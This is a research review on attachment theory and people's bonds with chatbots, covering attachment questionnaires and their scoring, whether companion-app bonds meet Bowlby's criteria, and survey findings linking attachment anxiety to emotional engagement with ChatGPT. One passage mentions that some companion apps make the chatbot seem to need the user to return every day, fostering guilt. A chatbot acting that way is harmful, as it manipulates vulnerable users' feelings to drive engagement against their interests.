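# Attachment theory and human–chatbot interaction: user vulnerability and how AI systems should respond

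## What is adult attachment, and how is it measured?

Attachment theory describes how people form, keep and lose close emotional bonds. The British psychoanalyst John Bowlby developed it from the 1950s onwards to explain why infants become so distressed when separated from a parent. Other psychologists later extended it to friendship, romance and grief. Now that chatbots can hold long and seemingly warm conversations, researchers also apply it to people who turn to software for comfort or company. They do so partly because the theory's questionnaires measure how much a person fears rejection and how much they avoid closeness, and either trait might help predict who comes to depend on a chatbot.

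### From infants to adult partners

When Bowlby began his work, psychoanalysts and learning theorists mostly held that a baby bonds with its mother because she feeds it. *An Overview of Attachment Theory and Research* (Mikulincer and Shaver, 2023) traces his break with that view to his clinical work with families, a report on children orphaned by the Second World War, and animal studies in which the young bonded with a mother for reasons other than food. Bowlby proposed that infants evolved a separate motivational system for staying close to a protective adult, because doing so made them more likely to survive.

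This attachment system works somewhat like a thermostat. The child keeps checking whether the caregiver (the "attachment figure") is near and responsive. If so, the child plays and explores. If not, or if something frightening happens, the child searches, cries and clings until the caregiver is close again.

Mary Ainsworth, an American developmental psychologist who had worked for Bowlby in London, supplied the observations. She visited mothers and infants in Uganda every two weeks for several months, and later her team in Baltimore watched infants at home through their first year. She also devised a laboratory procedure, the Strange Situation, in which a parent leaves a one-year-old in an unfamiliar room and then returns. The child's response to the return is the most informative part. According to the University of Illinois' *Adult Attachment Theory and Research*, about 60% of children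 are upset by the separation but seek the parent out on return and settle quickly. Ainsworth's successors call these children secure. Up to 20%, called anxious, become extremely distressed and then both want comfort and resist it. Another 20% or so, called avoidant, show little distress and turn away from the returning parent, although measures of heart rate and stress hormones suggest that the separation upsets them too.

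These patterns matched what Ainsworth's team had seen in the families' homes. Mothers of secure infants tended to respond when the child needed them, mothers of avoidant infants tended to rebuff the child, and mothers of anxious infants responded inconsistently. Most of the later research drew on White families in Europe and North America, so it is less certain than textbooks suggest that the details apply to other families.

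In 1987 Cindy Hazan and Phillip Shaver argued that romantic love relies on the same system that attaches infants to their caregivers. Adults, too, feel safer when a partner is near and responsive, and turn to the partner when ill or afraid. Hazan and Shaver wrote three short paragraphs, one for each infant pattern, and asked adults to pick the one that fitted them. The anxious paragraph includes the line "I often worry that my partner doesn't really love me". About 60% chose the secure paragraph and about 20% chose each of the others, proportions similar to those found in infants. This resemblance is weaker evidence than it looks, because asking adults to pick one of three paragraphs sorts them into three groups whether or not three types exist.

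### What makes a bond an attachment

Psychologists look for four functions to distinguish attachments from the many other relationships that matter to people. The person tries to stay close to the attachment figure, or at least in regular contact (proximity maintenance). The figure serves as a safe haven, someone to turn to for comfort when distressed, and as a secure base, someone whose dependable support lets the person explore and act independently. Losing the figure, or being unable to reach them, causes separation distress. *Adult Romantic Attachment* (Fraley and Shaver, 2000) groups the same features into three functions by treating separation distress as part of proximity maintenance.

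Hazan and her colleagues asked people of different ages whom they relied on for each attachment function, and concluded that young people move the functions from parents to friends and partners in a set order: closeness, then safe haven, then secure base. In research that Fraley and Shaver describe, a full romantic attachment took about two years to form on average, though some couples never form one.

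Measuring how strongly someone is attached is harder because, as Fraley and Shaver point out, the result depends on which questions researchers ask. Secure people look the most attached when researchers count the benefits of a bond, such as comfort and confidence, but anxious people look the most attached when researchers count distress at separation. The same problem applies to studies of bonds with machines. Mikulincer and Shaver allow that therapists, pets and God can act as attachment figures, but whether a chatbot can is disputed.

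### Working models and the two insecure strategies

Repeated experience with caregivers leaves a person with expectations about whether others will respond, which Bowlby called internal working models. Simpson and Rholes (2017), in *Adult attachment, stress, and romantic relationships*, describe them as if/then propositions, such as "if I am upset, then I can count on my partner to support me." One part of a working model concerns whether other people respond, and the other concerns whether the self is worth responding to. People tend to fit new partners into the model they already have, even when the evidence contradicts it, though strongly contradictory experience can revise it.

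People who expect a response ask for help when they are distressed. Attachment researchers describe two other strategies that people use when they don't expect one.

Hyperactivation means amplifying distress to win a response. The person watches the partner closely for signs of withdrawal and repeatedly seeks reassurance. This makes sense for a child whose parent responds only sometimes, since louder protest may work, but in adults it often backfires. A later review, *Adult attachment orientations and well-being during the transition to parenthood* (Simpson and Rholes, 2018), describes the expected sequence: the anxious person's attention stays fixed on the threat, so reassurance doesn't settle the distress; the partner tires of giving it; and the anxious person takes the partner's fatigue as further rejection.

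Deactivation means suppressing one's needs to avoid disappointment. The person keeps an emotional distance, plays down threats and handles trouble alone, as a child might learn to do with a parent who rejects every approach. When couples part at airports, highly avoidant people seek less physical contact than others do. They still benefit from the right kind of support. In difficult conversations, practical help calms them more than emotional support does, presumably because it doesn't threaten their independence.

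Simpson and Rholes emphasize that anxious people are not always clingy and avoidant people are not always withdrawn. Anxious people become clingy mainly under the stress of a threat to the relationship, and avoidant people withdraw mainly under pressure to be intimate or to give or accept support. A committed partner can reduce both tendencies.

### Two dimensions and four styles

In the 1990s Kelly Brennan, Catherine Clark and Shaver pooled the statements from existing attachment questionnaires, examined which answers went together, and found two dimensions. Attachment anxiety is how much a person fears rejection or abandonment and seeks reassurance in close relationships. Attachment avoidance is how uncomfortable a person is with closeness and how much they prefer self-reliance. Anxiety is associated with hyperactivation, and avoidance with deactivation.

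An attachment style is a label for a position on the two dimensions, and "insecure" means a high score on either or both. The older names in the table come from the psychologist Kim Bartholomew, who in 1990 split Hazan and Shaver's avoidant type in two. She argued that some avoidant people keep their distance to protect their independence, and others because they expect to be hurt.

| Style | Attachment anxiety | Attachment avoidance | Bartholomew's name |
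|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | Low | Low | Secure |
| Anxious | High | Low | Preoccupied |
| Avoidant | Low | High | Dismissing |
| Anxious-avoidant | High | High | Fearful |

### How the questionnaires work

The standard instruments are the Experiences in Close Relationships questionnaire (ECR) of 1998 and its revision, the ECR-R. *The Experiences in Close Relationships-Revised (ECR-R) Questionnaire* (Fraley, Waller and Brennan, 2000) lists 36 statements, 18 for anxiety and 18 for avoidance, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One anxiety statement is "I'm afraid that I will lose my partner's love", and one avoidance statement is "I prefer not to show a partner how I feel deep down". Some statements are reverse-scored. Agreeing with "I rarely worry about my partner leaving me" indicates low anxiety, so the scorer subtracts the rating from 8, which turns a 6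 into a 2. The score for each dimension is the average of its 18 ratings.

*Information on the Experiences in Close Relationships-Revised (ECR-R) Adult Attachment Questionnaire*, by the psychologist R. Chris Fraley, uses a man named Chris as a scoring example. Chris gives mostly 1s, 2s and 3s to the anxiety statements. After the reversals, his answers total 42 across the 18 anxiety statements, an average of 2.33, and 39 across the 18 avoidance statements, an average of 2.17. Among more than 17,000 people who took the questionnaire online in the early 2000s, the averages were 3.56 for anxiety and 2.92 for avoidance, with standard deviations of 1.12 and 1.19. Chris is about one standard deviation below average on anxiety and a little over half a standard deviation below on avoidance, which makes him relatively secure. Fraley warns against relying on these norms because the sample was whoever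 took the test on the internet.

The ECR-R asks about romantic partners, which is awkward for someone who has none. Fraley's *Relationship Structures (ECR-RS) Questionnaire* describes a shorter questionnaire with nine statements about "this person". Six measure avoidance and three measure anxiety ("I'm afraid that this person may abandon me"). Researchers can ask about a mother, a father, a partner or a friend, or reword the statements to cover close relationships in general. They could also use the same format to ask about a chatbot, but the answers might not mean the same thing.

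Researchers also use an older method, the Adult Attachment Interview, to assess how coherently adults talk about their childhood relationships with their parents. Its results correlate only weakly with questionnaire scores, so a finding about people classified as "avoidant" by one method may not hold for those classified that way by the other.

### Why researchers prefer scores to types

Statistical tests suggest that attachment varies by degree rather than by type, in infants as well as adults. Magazine quizzes and some published studies sort people into styles, but there are no natural boundaries between the four styles.

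Researchers who want groups anyway usually make a median split, which labels everyone at or above the sample's median as high and everyone else as low. If the median for anxiety is 3.5, someone who scores 3.6 is grouped with someone who scores 6.5 rather than with someone who scores 3.4. The label also depends on who else took part, because half of any sample is labeled high in anxiety, however secure the sample is. The "anxious" users in one study may therefore score lower on anxiety than the "secure" users in another.

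The split also loses information. If anxiety scores follow a bell curve, splitting them at the median reduces their correlation with any other measure to about 80% of its original value, so a true correlation of .30 appears as .24. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 means a perfect one.) Splitting both dimensions causes further distortion when they are correlated. Simpson and Rholes call anxiety and avoidance relatively uncorrelated, but the correlation in Fraley's online sample was .40. With bell-shaped scores, a correlation of that size would put about 32% of people in the secure group, 32% in the anxious-avoidant group and only 18% in each of the other two. Fraley offers the method only to people who must use groups, such as students whose dissertation supervisors require it.

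He recommends regression instead, a method that estimates the contribution of each dimension while holding the other constant:

outcome = constant + b₁ × anxiety + b₂ × avoidance + error

If the outcome is hours spent with a chatbot, for example, a positive b₁ and a b₂ of zero would mean that use rises with anxiety regardless of avoidance, so anxious and anxious-avoidant people would both be heavy users. A positive b₁ and a negative b₂ would mean that the heaviest users are people who fear rejection but also want closeness. A study that measures only anxiety cannot distinguish between these cases.

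### How stable attachment is

Attachment scores are fairly stable over a month. Fraley reports that answers given 30 days apart correlate at about .80 for attachment to parents and .65 for attachment to romantic partners, even though some people broke up in between. In *Patterns of Stability in Adult Attachment*, Vicary, Fraley and colleagues (2011) measured 203 people daily for 30 days and another 388 weekly for a year. The results fitted a model in which each person's score varies temporarily around a stable level. A bad week can therefore shift someone's score without changing that level much.

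Attachment changes more over years. Mikulincer and Shaver cite a meta-analysis of 127 samples, with 21,072 people measured at intervals of two weeks to 29 years. The overall correlation between measurements of attachment security was .39, and it was lower when the gap exceeded 15 years. Life events account for some of the change. *Do life events lead to enduring changes in adult attachment styles?* (2020) followed more than 4,000 people through new relationships, job changes and other events. Half of the events were associated with an immediate shift in attachment, but people mostly returned to their earlier trajectories, and only a quarter of the events produced a lasting change in the average person.

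Attachment also varies with age. *First study to investigate how attachment style changes through multiple decades* (Jarrett, 2019) describes work by William Chopik and colleagues, who combined five American projects covering 628 people between the ages of 13 and 72. Anxiety was high in adolescence, rose into young adulthood and then fell, while avoidance declined steadily from adolescence on. Chopik's team had to extract the scores from a personality measure that wasn't designed to assess attachment, so the direction of these trends is more reliable than their exact size. Still, if a survey of chatbot users finds more attachment anxiety among the young, this may reflect what is normal for their age.

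There is little evidence that childhood fixes a person's attachment style. *A Prospective Longitudinal Study of the Associations Between Childhood and Adolescent Interpersonal Experiences...* (Dugan, Kunkel and colleagues, 2025) followed 705 people from infancy to about age 29. The quality of their early relationship with their mother predicted adult attachment in every kind of relationship, but typically explained only about 3% of the differences between people. Childhood friendships explained 9% of the differences in general avoidance and 2% in general anxiety.

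A person's attachment security also varies between relationships. Dugan and colleagues put the typical correlation between an adult's attachment to one close person and to another at around .20. Someone can trust a best friend completely and still feel insecure with a partner. A general attachment score is therefore a weak guide to how someone will feel about a particular companion, human or artificial.

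### Loneliness, dependence and problematic use

Loneliness is the felt lack of meaningful connection. People can live alone without being lonely, or be lonely in a marriage. The usual measure is the UCLA Loneliness Scale. Its current version has 20 questions about how often a person feels, for example, left out or close to people. Each answer is scored from 1 to 4, so totals range from 20 to 80. Large surveys often use a three-question version, which asks how often people lack companionship, feel left out and feel isolated.

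Loneliness and insecure attachment overlap, and Shaver came to attachment theory partly because chronically lonely adults reminded him of Ainsworth's insecure infants. The two are still distinct, since a securely attached widow may be very lonely for a year and an avoidant man with few friends may report no loneliness. Researchers who measure only one can easily attribute the other's effects to it.

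Writers often conflate emotional dependence on a chatbot with problematic use. Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot to manage one's feelings, to the point where its absence is distressing. Problematic use is use that the person cannot control and that continues despite harm or crowds out other parts of life. Long hours alone are not enough to establish either. A woman who talks to a chatbot for ten minutes every night and cannot settle when the service is down is emotionally dependent, but her use does not crowd out other parts of her life. A student who stays up until four with role-play stories and misses classes has problematic use, even if he could switch to another app tomorrow without distress.

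Attachment theory also gives a reason not to treat all reliance as a disorder. Bowlby held that people never outgrow the need for others in illness, loss or fear. But Mikulincer and Shaver emphasise that the attachment system is meant to provide comfort that frees a person to get on with other things, not to keep them clinging perpetually. By that standard, what a chatbot user does after the conversation matters as much as how often they come back.

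Companion apps, such as Replika, are chatbots designed and sold for friendship, romance or company. General-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are built for many tasks, but some users also treat them as company. People usually open a companion app looking for a relationship, while a bond with an assistant may begin with a practical task, such as writing a cover letter.

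## Is a bond with a chatbot an attachment?

Studies of chatbots use "attachment" to mean both a person's attachment style with other people and a bond with a particular chatbot. A woman with high attachment anxiety may use ChatGPT for her tax return and feel nothing for it, while a securely attached man may be devoted to his Replika companion. "Anxiously attached users" could therefore mean people who fear that a partner will leave them or people who fret about their chatbot.

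Researchers can measure people's attachment to others separately from their bond with a chatbot. In a study described in PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use*, participants filled in one questionnaire about fear of rejection and another about the strength of their emotional bond with the AI they used. *Using attachment theory to conceptualize and measure the experiences in human-AI relationships* (Yang and Oshio, 2025) reports a correlation of only .17 among young Chinese adults between attachment anxiety with people and a similar anxiety toward AI, so each accounts for about 3% of the variation in the other. For avoidance, the correlation was .00. An adult's attachment to one close person correlates about as weakly with their attachment to another, which makes the result for anxiety less surprising.

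### What would count as an attachment

Ainsworth treated attachments as one kind of affectional bond, and *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads* (Khan and Blagrove, 2026) applies her criteria to machines. An affectional bond is a lasting, emotionally important bond with a particular, irreplaceable figure. The person wants to stay close to that figure and is distressed when something separates them. The bond is an attachment only if the person also draws security from it, by turning to the figure for comfort and as a base from which to explore.

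Of the four functions, only safe haven and secure base can show that a bond is an attachment. Proximity maintenance and separation distress also occur in many close ties that are not attachments. A mother wants her baby near and misses it when they are apart, but she doesn't look to the baby for protection.

These criteria concern what the attached person does and feels. They don't require the attachment figure to be conscious or to return the person's love, and Khan and Blagrove accept that any pair could in principle meet them. The common objection that a chatbot only simulates care therefore doesn't settle whether the bond is an attachment, though it may be a good reason to worry about the bond.

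### The dispute over companion apps

In a May 2026 working paper, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, Julian De Freitas, who studies consumer psychology at Harvard Business School, argues that people who use companion apps show all four functions. *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*, from the HBS AI Institute, summarizes the paper and gives two of his examples. In a study of 14 Replika users, people built the app into their routines at lunch or before bed. In another study, Replika users rated their companion as closer than any human relationship except one with a family member, while users of a general-purpose assistant rated it below their human relationships.

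De Freitas calls AI companions "hyper attachment objects" because they combine features that other figures offer only in part. A companion app replies at once, affirms the user steadily and carries little risk of rejection, whereas a celebrity doesn't answer a fan and a friend may be asleep or annoyed. De Freitas thinks reliable support can be good for people, and he doesn't consider attachment harmful in itself or think that every user becomes addicted. In his view, problems may start when the app responds inconsistently, for instance after an abrupt update.

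*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a more skeptical critical review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, led by Onour Impram of Marmara University and Attila Szabo of Széchenyi István University. The team compared the measures used in 12 original studies of robots and chatbots with strict definitions of attachment and addiction. The team concluded that people form personally meaningful connections with these machines, but that the studies establish neither true attachment nor a distinct behavioral addiction. Impram told Dolan that researchers use "attachment," "dependence" and "addiction" for very different experiences.

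These positions conflict less than they seem to. De Freitas points to signs of each function among users, whereas the review assesses whether the studies establish the full pattern. Signs from different samples can't establish that pattern. If users in one study chat every night at bedtime and users in another grieve for a deleted companion, it doesn't follow that anyone does both, let alone shows all four functions.

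The review also has weaknesses. Its 12 studies are not exhaustive, two have not yet been peer-reviewed, and they mix chatbots with physical robots. The original search records did not survive, so the team checked each included source against published records, but outsiders can't reconstruct what the first search missed. The studies' failure to establish attachment also doesn't show that attachment is absent, particularly if few of them were designed to look for it.

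Researchers who study robots have debated the same question for longer. Khan and Blagrove cite one earlier paper that found no current human–robot relationship that qualifies as an attachment, and another that found that the usual questionnaires measure things associated with attachment, not attachment itself. The second paper still kept a looser definition because a strict one would exclude most of the ties that people form with robots. That is a reason to study weaker ties, but calling them attachments makes the theory less useful, because a term that covers any fondness for a machine no longer helps predict what a person will do when frightened or alone.

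### Testing the four functions

The most direct test so far is small. In April 2024, Yang and Oshio gave 56 Chinese adults, with an average age of 24, a standard questionnaire about whom they turn to, adapted to ask about AI such as ChatGPT. It had two questions for each attachment function.

| Function | Is AI among those you... | Yes |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity | most like to spend time with? | 23% |
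| Proximity | don't like to be away from? | 45% |
| Safe haven | want to be with when upset or down? | 20% |
| Safe haven | would count on for advice? | 75% |
| Secure base | would want to tell first about an achievement? | 16% |
| Secure base | can always count on? | 39% |

Yang and Oshio counted a function as present if a participant said yes to either of its two questions, and they report that 52% sought proximity to AI, 77% used it as a safe haven and 75% used it as a secure base. The secure base figure doesn't match the table. Nine people said yes to the first secure base question and 22 to the second, so at most 31 of 56 people (55%) said yes to either. The safe haven figure is possible, but it comes almost entirely from the question about advice, which people also count on search engines and accountants for. The question about being upset is much closer to what Bowlby meant by a safe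 haven, and only one person in five said yes to it.

*Proximity* is the easiest function to find and the least informative. Replika users' bedtime routines fit it, as do the 45% who dislike being away from AI, but people also dislike being away from their phones. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (2026) notes that the same amount of use can reflect casual enjoyment, occasional reassurance or heavy emotional reliance. Time spent together is a poor measure of attachment even in infancy. In the first study to follow attachments as they formed, babies did not reliably attach to whoever did most of the routine care. Better evidence would be a user seeking out one particular chatbot when an equally capable one is available, and doing so more when distressed.

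For the *safe haven* function, the best evidence comes from people who already have a strong bond. In *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) interviewed 52 users aged 18 to 35, recruited through Chinese social media. All of them used a chatbot for more than practical tasks, and 35 described it as a romantic partner. Twenty described confiding in it when distressed. Dolan also mentions a survey of student Replika users, one of the 12 studies in the review, in which 90% felt moderate to high social support from the app. Some users, then, probably do have a safe haven in a chatbot. These studies can't show how common this is, because they included only people who were already emotionally involved or already used a companion app.

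They also leave open whether the comfort works as it does in an attachment. Khan and Blagrove want evidence that threat triggers the search for comfort. They read "threat" broadly, since Bowlby's own list included illness, fatigue and unfamiliar surroundings. They note that a distressed user at three in the morning is both tired and alone. Researchers could therefore study this without frightening anyone. They could ask users to record their mood and tiredness several times a day, then check whether users turn to the chatbot more at bad moments and whether they then calm down more than they would with a different chatbot or a friend.

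The *secure base* function has the weakest support. Neither of Yang and Oshio's two questions is about exploration, which a secure base is meant to support. Someone may tell a chatbot about a promotion first because it is available at any hour, and may always count on it as they would on any reliable tool. A study would need to find that users take on difficult things, such as a job interview or a hard conversation with a sister, because they know the chatbot will be there afterwards. A user who talks to the chatbot instead of doing these things is using it as a safe haven at most.

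*Separation distress* is the function with the most vivid evidence. Chen and colleagues interviewed 52 users, 33 of whom described negative feelings when the AI was unavailable or lost its memory of them. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (2025) cites a survey of 123 Replika users in which those who rated the relationship more highly also reported more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that some users grieve when a company changes a companion's personality, and there is also experimental evidence of separation distress. But on Ainsworth's criteria, this distress is a feature of affectional bonds in general, and people also grieve when a television series ends.

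Grief after an update is stronger evidence of a bond to one particular figure. The user can feel that someone has gone even when the app, the name and the chat window stay the same. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (2026), a systematic review, includes a Norwegian interview study of 25 Replika users in which updates and glitches distorted the companion's identity and led to this kind of grief. But users may be upset simply because the new version is colder or worse. To rule that out, a researcher would have to replace the companion with one that is just as warm and capable but recognizably different, and see whether users still mind.

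For some companion-app users, the chatbot probably serves three of the four attachment functions, though nobody has shown all three in the same people. Yang and Oshio's figures suggest that for most users of general-purpose assistants, the chatbot is closer to a trusted adviser than to an attachment figure.

De Freitas points out that AI companions often appear to have feelings and needs, so users may start to look after them, which the four functions don't cover. Five of the 52 interviewees mentioned guilt, for example at neglecting the AI, and four described responding to its moods or comforting it. Some apps encourage this by making the chatbot seem to need the user to return every day. In attachment theory, caring for someone and seeking protection from them involve separate systems, and an attachment figure should be, in Bowlby's phrase, stronger and wiser. A user who logs in every evening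 so that the companion won't be lonely is behaving more like a parent than a child.

### Other descriptions of the same behavior

A bond that falls short of attachment may fit another description, such as a parasocial relationship, a term that Donald Horton and Richard Wohl introduced in 1956 for the one-sided ties that audiences form with media figures. *Loneliness to consumption intention* notes that lonelier audiences rely more on such ties, perhaps to make up for missing company. Unlike television presenters, chatbots answer the user, and their answers are about the user. Researchers could test whether this matters by comparing the comfort people get from a live exchange with the comfort they get from listening to a favorite character talk to someone else. If the two are equally comforting, the bond is parasocial, but if the comfort depends on a reply to what the person has just said,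 parasocial theory isn't enough to explain it.

Anthropomorphism, which means attributing human thoughts, feelings or intentions to a machine, is a belief or perception rather than a bond. It may help a bond form, but either can occur without the other. Someone may be convinced that a chatbot is conscious and have no wish to talk to it. Conversely, in the interviews by Chen and colleagues, 14 of the 52 users acknowledged that the AI was a data-driven program, often while describing it as if it had a mind of its own. Researchers should therefore ask what users believe about the chatbot and separately observe whom they turn to when upset. Related research since the 1990s has shown that people apply social rules to computers that show social cues, which explains why someone might thank a chatbot but not why they would miss it.

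Ordinary companionship is harder to tell apart from attachment, because companions also enjoy each other's company and share secrets. Khan and Blagrove cite research on adults which found that the functions that provide security cluster together, while intimacy and disclosure form a separate group. People spread intimacy and disclosure across many close relationships, so telling a chatbot secrets is weak evidence of attachment. A better test is whether the person turns to it when distressed. Someone who opens the app when bored but calls a brother after a car accident is treating the app as a companion and relying on the brother as an attachment figure.

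A person may open a chatbot app at 11 p.m. out of habit, because they are in bed with a phone in their hand, without any emotional bond to the chatbot. If a holiday or a new job disrupts the routine, we would expect a habit to weaken, but someone with an attachment to find another time to talk. Distress should also have little effect on a habit, unless the person is used to opening the app when they feel bad. In that case, only their choice between chatbots, or their reaction to losing one, would distinguish habit from attachment.

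Khan and Blagrove propose a category that falls short of attachment, the affective social bond, in which one particular partner regulates a person's emotional and bodily state without necessarily providing security. This may well describe many devoted users' bonds with chatbots. A survey is not enough to establish such a bond, because a researcher must show that the person prefers this partner to an alternative and that the partner has a measurable effect on the body, such as lowering a stress response.

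### What the scales measure

Most of the research relies on questionnaires, so the findings depend heavily on the questions. Yang and Oshio built the Experiences in Human-AI Relationships Scale (EHARS) by adapting statements from questionnaires about people and pets. They wrote 20 candidate statements, tested them on 63 people and kept seven. Four measure anxiety toward AI, including "I often ask AI to show more feeling and affection." Three measure avoidance: "I don't feel comfortable opening up to AI," "I prefer not to be too close to AI" and "I prefer not to show AI how I feel deep down."

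In the main study, 242 people gave valid answers, and the seven statements divided into the two expected dimensions, anxiety and avoidance. Scores a month apart correlated at .69, about as strongly as attachment scores for romantic partners do. Participants averaged 2.26 out of 7 for anxiety toward AI and 3.95 for avoidance. Those higher in anxiety toward AI tended to have lower self-esteem. Yang and Oshio had also expected them to use AI more often, but they did not (the correlation was −.03).

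The EHARS is structured like an attachment style questionnaire, so its scores are hard to interpret when the user may have no relationship with the chatbot. Low anxiety and low avoidance indicate security with a spouse, but a chatbot user with the same scores could either feel safe with it or never have thought about the matter. High avoidance is also ambiguous. It suggests discomfort with intimacy when the other party is a partner, but not wanting to be close to software may simply be sensible. The anxiety statements are clearer, but they measure a wish for more affection and leave out the fear of abandonment. Yang and Oshio think users have little reason to feel that fear because AI is always available, though an abrupt update might give them one. According to Waseda University's statement about the study, *Attachment Theory* (2025), the findings do not mean that people are forming genuine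 emotional attachments to AI.

The AI Attachment Scale has a broader base, with 1,259 participants from Singapore and the United States across five studies. According to *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* (2026), its 15 items cover three dimensions. Emotional closeness concerns felt connection and comfort, which overlaps with the safe haven function but also with liking. Social substitution concerns using AI in place of human contact, which is closer to a possible consequence of dependence. Normative regard concerns treating AI with respect or moral consideration, which a person could do on principle without any bond. None of the three specifically covers separation or exploration, so a high total shows that AI matters to someone but not that it is an attachment figure. Andree Hartanto, who developed the scale with a colleague, has also published a separate scale for dependency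 on generative AI. Jones says in *Seeking romance with a companion chatbot* that without valid measures it is hard to know whether researchers are studying attachment, dependency, liking, trust or general use.

Chen and colleagues instead started from users' own accounts, coding 52 interviews into 48 themes. They wrote statements based on these themes and tested them on 673 Chinese users. The resulting Human–AI Affective Bonding Inventory has 20 items in four groups: emotional realism (experiencing the AI as sincere and caring even while knowing that it is artificial), separation anxiety, emotional investment and romantic intimacy. Only separation anxiety corresponds directly to one of the four attachment functions. The study set out to describe the bond without assuming that it is an attachment or that it is unhealthy, so the inventory shouldn't be used to show that someone is attached in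 Bowlby's sense. A user who enjoys an intense romance could also score high on much of it without being dependent.

Chen and colleagues also mention a 2025 scale by Hu and others that covers all four functions. In principle, it comes closest to measuring attachment, but like any questionnaire, it records what people say they would do when upset, which may differ from what they do.

### Dependence and addiction

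Labels are no more consistent in research on harm. For *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) searched two databases in July 2025 and found 37 studies of what they call problematic AI use. Some use dependence and addiction as synonyms, others describe dependence as usually milder than addiction, and at least eight don't define their main term. One study of "problematic use" is about plagiarism and cheating, and another, presented as a measure of reliance, is about emotional bonding.

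Dagnino and colleagues sorted the studies by what they had actually measured. Some examined compulsive use that resembles a behavioral addiction, others examined people who rely on AI to think for them, such as students whose skills decline as a result, and a third group examined emotional dependence. A student who can't write an essay without ChatGPT and a widower who can't sleep without saying goodnight to a companion might both score high on a "dependence" scale, but they need different kinds of help. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026) finds the same confusion in the scales. Some AI-specific scales measure symptoms of addiction, such as craving and withdrawal, and may mix emotional with practical dependence, while others measure strong emotional attachment but not signs of dependence.

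Offering a substitute is one way to separate these cases. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* proposes that some people's distress depends on the continuity of one particular AI relationship rather than on AI in general. The student should be satisfied with any assistant that writes as well, but the widower may not be. That alone wouldn't mean he was ill, since it is normal to grieve for something that mattered. The editorial is concerned only with people who repeatedly fail to adapt and whose daily lives suffer as a result, and it presents this as a hypothesis to test rather than a diagnosis.

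Emotional dependence can occur without the loss of control that marks an addiction. The studies that Dagnino and colleagues collected are poorly suited to tracing how a person moves from dependence to addiction. Of the 37 studies, most questioned people only once, 20 sampled college or university students, and 17 took place in China. A one-time survey can link emotional dependence to loneliness or anxious attachment, but it can't show which came first.

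## Do anxious and avoidant people use chatbots differently?

Anxious people report more emotional involvement with chatbots than others do, although they don't seem to use chatbots more often. The size of this difference in involvement varies a lot from sample to sample. Findings about avoidant people conflict. Nearly all of this evidence comes from one-time surveys.

### Attachment and everyday use of ChatGPT

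The most detailed study, *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), combines a survey with people's actual conversations. It surveyed 168 people aged 18 to 25 who had used ChatGPT at least ten times in the previous two weeks. Participants filled in a 12-statement version of the ECR about romantic partners and rated 11 statements about ChatGPT from 1 to 5. Three of the 11 measured emotional engagement: finding it easier to share personal struggles with ChatGPT than with people, feeling relief after discussing personal matters with it, and feeling emotionally understood.

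Attachment anxiety correlated with emotional engagement at .40. About 39% of participants agreed that it was easier to share struggles with ChatGPT than with people, and agreement with that one statement correlated with attachment anxiety at .44.

Wang and colleagues then used regression to separate anxiety from avoidance, controlling for age, gender and how often people used ChatGPT. In the table, a coefficient of .43 means that people one standard deviation higher in anxiety scored, on average, .43 of a standard deviation higher on emotional engagement.

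| Experience with ChatGPT | Attachment anxiety | Attachment avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional engagement | .43 | .01 (not significant) |
| Trust in its information | .27 | −.15 |
| Feeling more capable because of it | .13 | −.17 |
| Changes in writing, learning and professional communication | .19 | .03 (not significant) |
| Worry about relying on it too heavily | .18 (not significant) | .02 (not significant) |

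Together, the two attachment scores explained 13.5% of the differences in emotional engagement beyond what the control variables explained. They explained 10.8% for trust and less for the other outcomes.

Some of Wang and colleagues' conclusions are broader than their questions support. They describe anxious users as more likely to heed ChatGPT's advice, but the statements participants responded to were about writing style, learning and professional communication, not about whether to leave a partner. They measured trust with a single statement about accurate information. The only statement about dependence is about relying on ChatGPT "for tasks", so a person who can't sleep without talking to it could truthfully disagree.

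The results also don't show that anxious users are unworried. The estimate for worry (.18) is about as large as the one for changes in writing and learning (.19), but it is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The results don't show that anxious users depend on ChatGPT more, either, although the paper's introduction mentions "increased dependence".

The finding on trust contradicts earlier work. *Trust, Anxious Attachment, and Conversational AI Adoption Intentions in Digital Counseling* (Wu, Liew and Dorahy, 2025) cites a study by Gillath and others in which more anxious people trusted AI less, and heightening people's attachment anxiety reduced their trust. Wu and colleagues therefore predicted that anxious people would be less willing to use AI counseling. They surveyed 239 American adults who had never tried it and found the opposite, though the evidence was weak (p = .04). People may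 distrust AI as a technology and still want comfort from it. Anxious people who distrust ChatGPT may also be unlikely to use it often, in which case a study of frequent users would miss them.

### What a correlation of .40 means

Suppose that anxiety and engagement scores both follow a bell curve and correlate at .40. The chance that someone above the median on anxiety is also above the median on engagement is then

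1/2 + arcsin(0.40)/π ≈ 0.63

Of every 100 people in the more anxious half, about 63 would be in the more emotionally engaged half, compared with about 37 of every 100 in the less anxious half. If anxiety and engagement were unrelated, both numbers would be 50. Anxiety scores are useful for describing groups, but anyone who used them to pick out the emotionally engaged users would be wrong more than a third of the time.

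Even this may overstate the link for ordinary users. *Youth and emotional vulnerability predict chatbot appeal* (Greenwood and Shang, 2026) surveyed 361 Americans who had ever used a chatbot, half aged 18 to 24 and half 48 to 54. After controlling for age group, attachment anxiety correlated at only .15 with finding chatbots easier to interact with than people. By the same calculation, that raises the chance from 50% to about 55%. Anxiety had no significant association with finding chatbots comforting, even though the comfort scale included statements such as "chatbots are a great source of emotional support for me".

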